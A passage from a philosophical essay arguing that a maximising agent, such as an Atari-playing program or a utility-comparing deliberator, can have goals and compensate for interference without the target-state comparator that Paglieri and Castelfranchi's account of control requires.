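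A maximiser with no target-state, such as the Atari program, challenges both claims. No score would count as reaching its goal, so it does not need a comparator. Yet if the ball bounces unexpectedly, the program chooses its next move based on the new screen. Its behaviour therefore compensates for interference, as Frankfurt requires.

The defender might call "more points" a gradient, but gradients fit awkwardly with the definition of a goal. A better reply is that Paglieri and Castelfranchi mention the comparator only as an example of how goals adjust behaviour, and choosing again after each change could be another way. But they also say that goals describe target-states, and they would have to drop that claim from their account of control for this reply to work.

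A more sophisticated maximiser could also deliberate by comparing the expected utilities of an evening with a friend and an evening at work. It would use these utilities to evaluate the two evenings, and the better prospect would motivate it to act. Once it had started, it could keep choosing the best next step without ever comparing its situation with a target. So even an agent that chooses between ends can do without the control function as Paglieri and Castelfranchi define it, though it still needs some way to correct its mistakes.
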